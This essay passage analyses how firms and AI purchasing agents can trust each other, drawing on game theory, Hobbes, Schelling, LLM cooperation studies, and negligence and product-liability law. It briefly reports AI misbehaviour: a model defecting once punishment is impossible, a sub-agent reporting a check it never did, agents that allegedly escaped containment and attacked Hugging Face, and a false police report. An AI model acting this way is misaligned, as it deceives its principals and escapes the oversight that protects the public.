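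Suppose the company and the supplier develop a new bracket together. Each can commit its whole budget to the joint design, or defend itself by keeping some back for a standard one. If both commit, each gains 4. A firm that defends itself gains 3 whatever the other does, and a firm that commits alone gains 0. Let *q* be the probability that the other firm commits. Committing gains a firm 4*q* on average, which is more than the 3 it would gain by defending itself only when *q* is above 75%.

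Economists call this an assurance game. If two firms each put *q* at 70%, both will hold back and gain 3, although both would prefer 4 and neither wishes the other harm. Each firm's caution then confirms the other's doubts. If a court would award a deserted partner enough to raise its payoff from 0 to 2, committing becomes worthwhile once *q* is above 50%.

In other games, reassurance is useless or even harmful. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used these payoffs, in points worth two cents each, to study how people treat AI:

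| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 70 | 70 |
| The agent defects and the counterpart cooperates | 100 | 100 |
| The agent cooperates and the counterpart defects | 0 | 20 |
| Both defect | 30 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent scores 30 points more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the counterpart does. It has no reason to estimate *q*, because even certainty that the counterpart will cooperate would raise the payoff from defecting without giving the agent a reason to cooperate.

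Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Swerving is the cooperative choice. If the counterpart swerves with probability *q*, swerving yields an expected 70*q* + 20(1 − *q*) and driving on yields 100*q*, so the agent should swerve only if *q* is below 40%. This is the reverse of the assurance game, where the agent should cooperate only if the counterpart is likely enough to cooperate. An agent known to be careful therefore gives its counterpart a reason to drive on.

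### Hobbes and the party who pays first

A buyer who pays in advance faces a problem that Thomas Hobbes describes in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651). When two people make an agreement where no government exists, the one who "performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after", because words alone are too weak to restrain greed and anger. Whoever goes first betrays himself to his enemy, so any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void. Under a government that can force both to perform, that fear is no longer reasonable, and whoever agreed to go first must do so.

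In chapter 15, Hobbes extends this to the rest of morality. The laws of nature, such as keeping agreements, always oblige a person to want people to follow them. They oblige him to act on them only where he is secure, since someone who keeps every promise among people who keep none makes himself their prey. But a person who has enough assurance that others will comply has no excuse for not complying himself.

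Hobbes accepts fear as an excuse for not performing only if it comes from something that arose after the agreement, such as a new fact or a sign that the other party will not perform. He reasons that a worry that did not stop somebody from promising should not stop him from performing. Section 321 of the German Civil Code similarly lets a party bound to perform first refuse if it becomes apparent after the contract that the other's inability to perform puts what it is owed in return at risk. Suppose the purchasing agent knows that 3% of suppliers in a trade cheat. On Hobbes's argument, it can insist on escrow before it agrees to a deal, but it cannot agree to pay in advance and then cite the 3% as a reason not to pay. It can cite a change of bank account after the order, because that is a new fact.

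The prisoner's dilemma above shows what a court has to do to provide assurance. Suppose it imposes a 40-point fine on anyone who defects against a cooperating counterpart. Exploiting the counterpart now earns 60, less than the 70 for mutual cooperation. But cooperating alone still earns 0, against 30 when both defect. The dilemma has become an assurance game, in which the agent does better by cooperating only if *q* is above 75%. If the court also gives the 40 points to the victim, cooperating alone earns 40, and the agent should cooperate whatever it expects the counterpart to do. Here compensation provides more assurance than the fear of punishment, on which Hobbes mainly relied.

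The result depends on the court acting every time. If it acts in only half the cases, the expected penalty is 20 points, exploitation yields 80, and the dilemma returns. A company will rarely sue over 50 euros, and it cannot sue an agent whose owner it cannot find. Agents making deals like these are still close to Hobbes's state of nature, however good the country's courts are.

### Schelling and the first strike

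Fear can also make an agent attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks *he* is about to. Schelling first published this analysis in 1958 as *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. He wanted to know whether such fears could build on each other until two rational people shot.

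In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful first strike 0.5, being struck −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Let *P* be the chance that the other side attacks for no good reason, through madness or by mistake. Waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P*, and striking is worth 0.5(1 − *P*), so waiting is better as long as *P* is below 50%. More generally, if a successful first strike is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, waiting is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*.

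If two people both calculate, and both know the chance that each will attack irrationally, their fears do not build up. Either both choose to wait or both choose to attack. If each has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both can see that the other will otherwise choose to wait, so neither has anything to fear beyond that 20%. If one side's chance is 80%, the other attacks at once, and the first side, expecting this, attacks too.

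In Schelling's analysis, a spiral occurs only when fear changes how likely each side is to attack. A nervous homeowner facing a burglar may shoot without deciding to, and his nervousness frightens the burglar. Alarm systems produce the same effect even when people are calm. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, such as mistaking seagulls for bombers. Each side's false alarms endanger the other, which responds by making its own alarm more sensitive.

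Fraud filters could amplify each other. Suppose two agents each freeze 2% of their deals for their own reasons, and each adds half of the other's freezing rate to that 2%. Both rates settle at 4%, because 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04. If each adds nine tenths of the other's rate instead, both end up freezing 20% of their deals, even though neither has encountered more fraud.

Schelling's remedies make a first strike harder or less tempting. He compares the two sides to partners who do not fully trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. A modern version is an account that releases money only when both agents sign, and the company may benefit from paying the supplier's share of the fee.

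Courts help by making the striker give back what he took, which lowers *h*. At *h* = 0.1, striking first makes sense for either side only if the chance of an irrational attack is above 90%. The law of self-defence also forbids a strike until an attack is imminent, even when the odds favour striking sooner. That rule leaves the defender worse off if the attack comes, but a counterpart who knows that he will obey it has less reason to fear him. Courts take months, whereas an agent can empty a shared account in a second, so software agents have to rely more on the padlocks.

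### Who takes advantage of a cautious machine

Self-driving cars are the standard example of a player that always swerves in a game of chicken. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as this game. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian in the model gives way to a human driver but asserts her right to cross in front of a self-driving car, because she knows it isn't drunk or distracted and will follow the law.

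A collision is far worse than the table's score of 0. If it is worth minus 10,000 and the other chicken payoffs stay the same, the pedestrian should step out only when she is at least 99.7% sure that the car will stop. She should therefore wait if a human driver overlooks one pedestrian in a hundred, but she can step out if a self-driving car overlooks only one in 10,000. RSS also requires the car to avoid any collision it can, which makes her even surer that it will stop.

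Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could act with impunity around self-driving cars. His model suggests that this might lead to neighbourhoods built around walking, but also that slow progress through city traffic might put people off buying the cars. He told his university that he had not managed to test the model. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that the model assumes pedestrians can tell a self-driving car from an ordinary one.

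Karpus and his co-authors tested the general idea with people playing for money. In their trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. When a human first player handed over the decision, 75% of Americans in the second role chose to share. When an AI did so, only 34% chose to share. When asked beforehand, 79% had predicted that a human would cooperate and 83% that the AI would, so they had not expected worse of the AI.

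Cooperation was also lower with AI in the prisoner's dilemma (36%, against 49% with humans) and in chicken (56% against 69%). In an assurance game, where nobody gains by letting down a cooperative partner, the difference was small and not statistically significant (80% against 86%). So people took advantage of the AI when they stood to gain, rather than simply disliking it. In another game, those who exploited a cooperative partner felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

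Karpus and colleagues warn that publicly promising benevolent AI could encourage such behaviour. But the behaviour is not universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 56% shared with the AI and 66% with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42% cooperated with the AI and 41% with a human. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Both studies involved small sums and a single round between strangers, so neither shows how a supplier would treat a customer it hopes to keep.

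A purchasing agent that protects itself by giving way can be exploited. If it pays every disputed invoice under 50 euros because arguing costs more, suppliers' agents that notice can send more of them. If it instead contests a random fifth of these invoices, a false invoice for 50 euros stops being profitable once getting caught costs the sender more than 200 euros, for example in lost orders. A self-driving car cannot use this tactic with pedestrians who step in front of it, because it cannot threaten to hit some of them. Escrow avoids the purchasing agent's problem, because a supplier gains nothing by pressing a false claim against it.

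### Dealing with the same counterpart again

Lost orders matter only if the parties expect to trade again. Conditional strategies rely on that expectation. The best known, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A harsher one, grim trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

Suppose each player earns 2 points a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, a player who exploits a cooperator earns 3, and after each round there is an 80% chance of another. The game then lasts five rounds on average. Against a grim-trigger player, who defects forever once the other player defects, cooperating throughout earns an average of 2 × 5 = 10 points, while defecting from the start earns 3 + (1 × 4) = 7. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if the chance of another round is at least 50%. This argument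 fails if both players know which round is the last. Each should defect in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) that language models did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which reward self-interest, but worse in games that required coordination. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once.

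*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus played close to tit for tat, cooperating 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so another player could gain by defecting against it.

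Models that had behaved alike differed in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when nobody could punish it any more. Opus still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, while people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. A buyer placing a last order with a supplier should therefore use escrow, or avoid mentioning that the order is the last.

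A buyer also cannot assume that the next version of a model will behave like the present one. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso's figures for individual frontier models are rough because each model played each combination of game and opponent only once. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

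Unforgiving strategies work badly when agents make honest mistakes. If two grim-trigger agents each botch 1% of their orders, the chance that they are still trading after 50 orders each is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent in commerce can respond more flexibly, by claiming a refund or placing a smaller order next time. It may lawfully answer a defection by taking its business elsewhere, but not by cheating in return.

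### Repetition, reputation and contracts compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting six language models to cooperate, after telling each to maximise its own points. In single games without any of these methods, the newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly always defected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's tests, probably because the models there met the same partner repeatedly.

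On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models scored 0.07 without help and 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly. When partners changed every round and each model saw its new partner's record, they scored 0.32. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners lowered the score to 0.23. This is discouraging for reputation systems, which would need agents to use such records.

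Mediation and contracts did better. Mediation, which let players hand their decision to a third party, scored 0.70. Contracts, which moved points between players according to what they did, scored 0.80. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned most. Cooperation almost disappeared without any such arrangement, but rose to almost 100% under repetition, mediation or contracts.

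These results favour Hobbes, since enforceable payments had more effect than reputation. But they overstate the value of contracts, because the game made every payment automatically. In the experiments by Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, the models that broke their catering contracts faced no automatic enforcement. In the parts order, an escrow service comes closest to providing such enforcement.

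### Programs that read each other

Software could in principle reassure a counterpart in a way that people can't, by showing it the rule by which it decides. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's text. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 70 points. A player who changes it to exploit the other gets 30, so neither has a reason to change it, even though the game is played only once.

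The rule is fragile, since one extra space in a program makes both defect. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that avoids this problem. It cooperates without running a simulation in, say, 5% of cases, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulations cooperates without simulating further. At 5%, that takes 20 levels on average. Every level above then copies the cooperation, so both programs cooperate.

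An agent built on a language model cannot easily offer this kind of proof. Its behaviour depends on private instructions from its deployer and on billions of numbers that its provider may keep secret and that nobody can read like a program. A counterpart that received all of this would still need evidence that the agent it is dealing with runs on it. Simulating the agent 20 levels deep would take a lot of computation, and a company that hands over a working copy of its purchasing agent also lets the supplier rehearse the negotiation.

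A weaker substitute is to tell agents how similar they are. If an agent knows that its counterpart will probably reason as it does, it may expect the counterpart to make the same decision. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that this information can lead language models to cooperate. However, an agent that intends to cheat can also claim to be similar.

Making the deal readable and leaving the agents private is more practical. For example, every player in *CoopEval* knew in advance what the mediator would do. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both had handed over their decision, and defect for a player who had done so alone. An escrow program can be just as short. It holds the 500 euros, pays the supplier when the carrier confirms delivery, and otherwise returns the money after 30 days. Both companies can read it before they agree, and neither has to understand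 the other's agent. However, the program cannot check the contents of the box, so it pays for 50 cracked brackets if the carrier confirms their delivery.

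## Who answers when reliance fails

Suppose the carrier confirms delivery, the escrow program pays the supplier 500 euros, and the company builds one of the cracked brackets into a machine. The supplier knew the brackets were factory rejects and sold them as sound. Weeks later the bracket breaks and injures the customer who bought the machine, at a cost of 100,000 euros. By then nobody can find the supplier. The customer sues the company, whose purchasing agent had trusted the supplier.

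### Four versions of the accident

What the company owes in negligence depends on what its agent had in front of it, and when.

In the version most favorable to the company, its reliance was justified. The supplier was a registered company, an independent laboratory had certified the batch, and the purchasing agent had compared the batch numbers. If one such batch in 10,000 still contains a dangerous reject, a 40-euro sample test would have prevented an expected harm of only 10 euros, so skipping it was not negligent on either reading of the principle. The customer can then claim only against the supplier, which has vanished, so he bears the whole 100,000-euro loss even though he had no part in the decision to rely on the supplier.

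If an exception applied, the company was negligent too. Suppose the batch number on the certificate differed from the one on the brackets, and the agent received both numbers but didn't compare them. The supplier's fraud does not excuse the company, because buyers ask for certificates to catch bad brackets.

The company may also have had the last chance to prevent the harm. Suppose it bought the brackets carefully. Two days before the machine left the factory, another buyer emailed to say that this supplier's brackets were breaking, but the purchasing agent filed the message as advertising.

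English judges once decided whole cases by who had the last chance to avoid the harm. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a donkey's owner had tied its forefeet together and left it on the highway, where a wagon ran it over. The owner recovered damages despite his own negligence, because the wagon driver could have avoided the donkey with ordinary care. American lawyers call this rule "last clear chance". It softened the old rule that a careless victim got nothing, and it lost most of its purpose once courts could divide a loss between the parties. California's supreme court abandoned it as a separate rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), which introduced comparative fault in the state. A court can now increase the company's share of the loss for ignoring the email without releasing the supplier from liability.

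Companies that use software should welcome the change. A human buyer stops thinking about an order once it has arrived, but an agent may keep reading messages about it until the machine is shipped. A rule that put the whole loss on whoever could have acted last would therefore nearly always put it on the relying agent's owner.

A company cannot protect itself from liability by making its agent unable to act. In *British Columbia Electric Railway v. Loach* (1916), a man rode in a wagon onto a level crossing without looking out for trams. The tram driver saw the wagon from about 400 feet away. Good brakes would have stopped the tram within 300 feet, but the company had sent it out with defective ones. The judges held the company liable because its own negligence had deprived it of the last chance to avoid the collision. A deployer whose agent can release payments but cannot halt an order is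 in a similar position.

Finally, the defector may be the company's own sub-agent. Suppose the supplier honestly described the brackets as rejects for decorative use only, but the sub-agent that had to compare this description with the load reported a pass without doing so. A court cannot assign the sub-agent a share of fault because it is not a legal person, so the share that a cheating supplier would have borne can only go to the people and companies behind the sub-agent.

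### Dividing the loss

Under comparative fault, a court assigns a percentage of responsibility to each party whose fault contributed to the harm. Suppose that in the case of the mismatched batch numbers, it assigns 70% to the supplier and 30% to the company. These percentages determine how the two should share the loss, but not who pays the supplier's 70,000 euros if nobody can find the supplier.

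Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, usually shortened to "joint", the victim can collect the full sum from any one of them, and whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares. German law makes wrongdoers responsible for the same damage jointly liable. California has mixed the two since 1986. Wrongdoers there are generally jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If the customer has 60,000 euros of economic loss and 40,000 of pain and suffering, the mixed rule lets him collect 60,000 plus 30% of 40,000, or 72,000, from a wrongdoer with a 30% share.

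| Rule | The customer recovers from the company | The customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Company not negligent | 0 euros | 100,000 euros |
| Several liability | 30,000 euros | 70,000 euros |
| California's mixed rule | 72,000 euros | 28,000 euros |
| Joint and several liability | 100,000 euros | 0 euros |

Somebody has to bear the risk that the supplier disappears, and joint liability puts that risk on the company that chose the supplier. The company could have insisted on a counterpart with a verified owner and a deposit, while the customer had probably never heard of the supplier. Joint liability still looks unfair to a company that was 30% at fault and pays for everything.

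The rule also affects how careful the company will be. In an earlier example, a rejected part injured someone in one order in a thousand, and a 40-euro test would have prevented the injury. If suppliers always vanish and courts always divide fault 70 to 30, skipping the test costs the company on average 30 euros per order under several liability and 100 euros under joint liability, so the test is worth buying only under joint liability. But joint liability may also lead companies to refuse to deal with any small or new supplier, including the honest ones.

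A percentage split is especially awkward when one party cheated and the other merely failed to notice. Worse cheating raises the cheat's percentage and so lowers the company's, even though the danger of cheating was the company's reason to check. The American Law Institute's restatement of the law on apportionment (2000) therefore makes a party that negligently failed to protect someone from a specific intentional wrong jointly liable for the wrongdoer's share as well. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California appeals court instead limited a bar with poor security to its own share of the damages for pain and suffering after an attacker injured a man outside. The jury had put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim, so the bar owed only 20% of those damages.

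### From the agent to the company

All this assumes that the purchasing agent's mistakes count as the company's. Agency law makes that connection for human agents, who bind their principal when they act within the authority they have been given, including authority they can reasonably take to be implied. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant told in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. No one has mentioned money, so he probably has authority to use a $150 courier, even though the post would cost $75.

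If an employee spends 150 dollars when his employer has set a limit of 100, he might have to pay the extra 50 himself. Desai and Riedl give a similar example. Software has no money of its own, so the excess falls on the company, the seller or the provider. Agency law also depends on what an agent "reasonably believes" and on whether it agreed to act for the principal, and neither idea fits a program well. Desai and Riedl therefore don't want courts to apply agency law to software directly. They use the law as a list of harms to prevent, mostly by technical means, such as interfaces through which an agent can request only certain operations.

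A company's responsibility for its software does not depend on agency law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two programs can make a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. According to Desai and Riedl, the airline in essence argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. It also saw no reason why the passenger should have checked one page of the site against another, so he was in effect entitled to rely on the airline.

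Liability for injuries to outsiders is harder to settle, because countries differ on whether a careful principal is liable for harm its helpers cause. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, explains that under German law a principal is liable for harm caused by its human or artificial assistants only if it was at fault itself, for instance in supervising them. French law is stricter. The German Civil Code presumes that the principal was at fault when the assistant is human, but it is unsettled whether a victim can use that presumption when the assistant is software. A German company that chose, instructed and monitored its sub-agent properly might therefore owe the injured customer nothing in negligence for the invented pass.

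Care requires a principal to supervise each assistant and, as Mayrhofer points out, to coordinate how they work together. Even if the company has reliable agents for certificates and deliveries, it falls short if neither has the job of comparing batch numbers. Adding an employee to approve the result may not fix this, since a clerk who approves 300 orders an hour, for example, is probably not reading them. Mayrhofer discusses research showing that people working with AI sometimes rely on it too much and sometimes too little, and employers need to allow for both.

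The provider of the purchasing agent can also be negligent. If it learns from other customers that the agent skips batch numbers whenever a certificate is a scanned image, it should fix the fault or warn the companies using the agent. The deployer is better placed to decide which orders are too dangerous to leave to the agent. A court could find both negligent, and their shares would either come out of the 30% or add to it.

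The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. These claims in Europe therefore still depend mainly on national law.

### When being careful is no defence

The entitlement to rely is a defence against a charge of carelessness, so it is little help where liability does not depend on carelessness. For the injured customer, the most important such area is product liability. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the manufacturer was. This includes injuries caused by a defective component that the manufacturer built in. The company made the machine, so it must pay for the injury the bracket caused, even in the version of the example where it was fully justified in relying on the supplier.

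The company also cannot shift part of the claim onto the missing supplier. If two businesses are liable under the directive for the same damage, they are jointly liable, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a business's liability to the victim. The customer recovers 100,000 euros from the company, which can then look for the supplier. Only fault on the customer's side can reduce the sum.

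The directive, as corrected in May 2026, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Products that reached the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive it replaces.

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's own device or in the cloud. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an earlier print of the same law, treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company is also a manufacturer if it develops an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies somebody else's product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market or into service.

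A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". The phrase resembles the Californian right to expect careful conduct, but it concerns the machine instead of the people behind it. A driver hit by a self-driving taxi that ran a red light can therefore argue that the taxi was less safe than the public may expect, even if its provider took care. This makes the gap that criminal lawyers accept for punishment narrower for compensation. Some gap remains because a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available would not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove that defence in some circumstances.

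A court judging whether a product is defective must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that can be expected to work with it, including connected ones. Suppose a home heating controller overheats a bedroom because another firm's sensor wrongly reports that the room is freezing. The controller's maker cannot defend itself simply by saying that the sensor should have worked. If false readings are foreseeable, people may be entitled to expect a controller that copes with them, which is close to applying the foreseeability reading to machines.

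According to the preamble to the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer has not consented to a connection merely by making it technically possible. The provider of a purchasing agent would therefore not be liable for defects in a supplier's agent just because the two can exchange messages, but it has to design its own agent with such messages in mind. Under the same preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

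If a security flaw makes a product defective and a thief uses the flaw to cause harm, the thief's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. However, a victim who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm may receive less compensation.

Victims may also find it easier to prove their case. A claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The customer would not have to explain how the purchasing agent works internally.

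The directive does not cover most of the losses in the parts order, though. It protects only human beings, and only against injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses. The company that pays 500 euros to a thief still has to rely on contract, fraud or negligence.

Even the customer's claim might fail if he brought it against the provider of the purchasing agent rather than the maker of the machine, because the agent only bought the bracket that hurt him. The preamble also excludes mere information from the definition of a product, and lawyers could argue over whether an agent's false statement that a bracket is sound is information or a malfunction.

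### The defence that the AI did it

In California, a company cannot defend itself by saying that its AI agent acted alone. Under section 1714.46 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section comes from Assembly Bill 316, which the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

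The section removes a defence without creating a new ground of liability. A customer suing in negligence must still show that somebody was negligent, and a defendant may still argue that it took every reasonable precaution. The section also preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A company whose reliance was justified can therefore argue that it could not have foreseen the supplier's fraud. It can also ask the jury to assign most of the fault to the supplier, but probably not to the supplier's agent, unless a court treats software as an entity.

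California is also suing OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It bases the case on OpenAI's own choices, so the case does not depend on whether the agents had intentions of their own. OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

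In the complaint, the California Attorney General also argues that businesses and members of the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This applies the responsibility reading to a new setting, where the people at risk may leave containment to the company that runs the tests, even though they now know that it has failed before.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state filed the case on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened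 its safeguards. In early December the case was pending, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

Several nonprofit organisations brought a broader case the same month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its examples of agents acting without human control include a false report to the Philadelphia police. Neither suit is likely to produce a ruling on how to divide a victim's loss, because the nonprofits ask only for court orders and the state seeks orders, penalties and profits, not compensation for a particular victim.

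### Measuring responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to define responsibility precisely enough for a program to calculate it. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern start from the ordinary test for a cause, which is whether the outcome would have been different without it. They then measure how far a situation is from passing that test.

Their example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six majority voters could have changed the result alone, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed it. Five of the others would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive. In general, if *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a vote decisive, the degree of responsibility is

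1 / (*k* + 1).

At 11–0, *k* is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. This matches a common intuition that each person in a large majority matters less.

In the bracket example, the customer is injured if the supplier ships rejects and the company does not test them. Nobody would have been hurt if the supplier had shipped sound brackets or the company had tested the brackets it received. Either change would have been enough on its own, so the formula gives the fraudulent supplier and the lawful company the same degree of responsibility, 1.

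It can even rank the buyer higher than the suppliers. Suppose two suppliers each ship a reject for the same machine, either reject alone would injure the customer, and one test by the buyer would have exposed both. Each supplier's fraud would have been decisive only if the other supplier had been honest, so each supplier scores 1/2, while the buyer still scores 1.

Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, separate from the degree of responsibility, based partly on what an agent believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. If the company believed that one certified batch in 10,000 was dangerous, its blame for skipping the test is 0.0001. If the supplier knew that its brackets would break and thought it 90% likely that nobody would test them, its blame is 0.9.

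That separates the two, but only by what each believed, so a company that never thought about rejects would get zero blame for the same conduct. Courts avoid this by asking what the company *should* have known, and one can likewise calculate blame from what a reasonable buyer would believe. Good statistics then count against the company, as they do on the foreseeability reading.

Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock added norms in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015). They rank possible situations by how normal they are, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. A factor counts as a stronger cause if changing it leads to a more normal situation. In one of their examples, taken from an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, an administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her with none when she needs one. Assistants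 are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. Most people said that the professor had caused the problem, even though it depended equally on both.

This approach suits the principle of reliance very well. Suppliers normally ship sound brackets, and buyers rarely test brackets that come with a valid certificate, so the supplier's fraud ranks as a stronger cause than the company's failure to test. If the batch numbers don't match, the company would normally investigate, so its failure to do so ranks closer to the fraud. But someone has to supply the ranking, because the formula can apply a rule about when a buyer may rely on a seller but can't produce one.

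*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (2013), by David Lagnado, Tobias Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan, describes another way expectations affect judgments of responsibility. When people judged players in team games, their judgments depended partly on whether a player could have changed the result, as Chockler and Halpern proposed, and partly on how important that player's contribution had seemed beforehand. By that standard, a laboratory that everyone depends on is more responsible for a missed fault than whoever does an optional second check.

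*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, added the cost of acting otherwise to the measure of blame. The blame score is the amount by which an alternative act would have reduced the chance of harm, multiplied by (*N* − *c*)/*N*, where *c* is the extra cost of the alternative and a larger *N* makes cost count for less. Suppose *N* is 1,000 euros. Testing would have cost the company 40 euros and reduced the risk by 0.0001, so its score is 0.0001 × 0.96, or just under 0.0001. If shipping sound brackets would have cost the supplier 300 euros more and reduced the risk by 0.9, its score is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

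The supplier's score is below 0.9 because the formula treats the profit from cheating as a partial excuse. A court would weigh the cost of an extra precaution, but not the profit lost by refraining from fraud. As with normality, a legal rule has to determine which costs the formula counts.

None of these scores determines how a court should split 100,000 euros. The degrees need not add up to 1, and in the 6–5 election they add up to 6. Dividing each party's degree by the total would split the bracket loss 50-50 on Chockler and Halpern's first measure, but would leave the company with about 0.01% of it on their measure of blame. The scores are more useful to an engineer searching the records of a hundred agents for those that could have stopped a failure, though they don't show whether any of those agents was obliged to stop it.

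### Making the receiver responsible

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Mark Burgess, a developer of Promise Theory, allocates responsibility in nearly the opposite way to the principle of reliance. He wrote it that August, after reports of AI agents escaping their containment. Promise Theory describes systems of independent agents, human or artificial, through the promises they make. Its basic premise is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another.

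From this he derives the Downstream Principle. A provider can offer a service and do its best to deliver it, but the receiver decides whether to accept it, and can accept several offers in case one fails. The receiver is therefore the one responsible for securing the service. He compares the provider to a person throwing a ball, who does not decide whether somebody will catch it. Applied to AI, the principle means that a language model need not answer a prompt, and the agent need not act on the answer. If a tool gives the agent false results, the agent is responsible for rejecting them. The agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for it.

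This is sound as engineering advice. If the company needs 50 brackets by Friday, it should not depend on one promise from one supplier, and a second supplier would help it more than a strong legal claim against the first. Burgess is also right that often only the recipient of a service can tell whether it meets the recipient's needs. The argument is strongest when the relying party is a machine that can check a result in a second.

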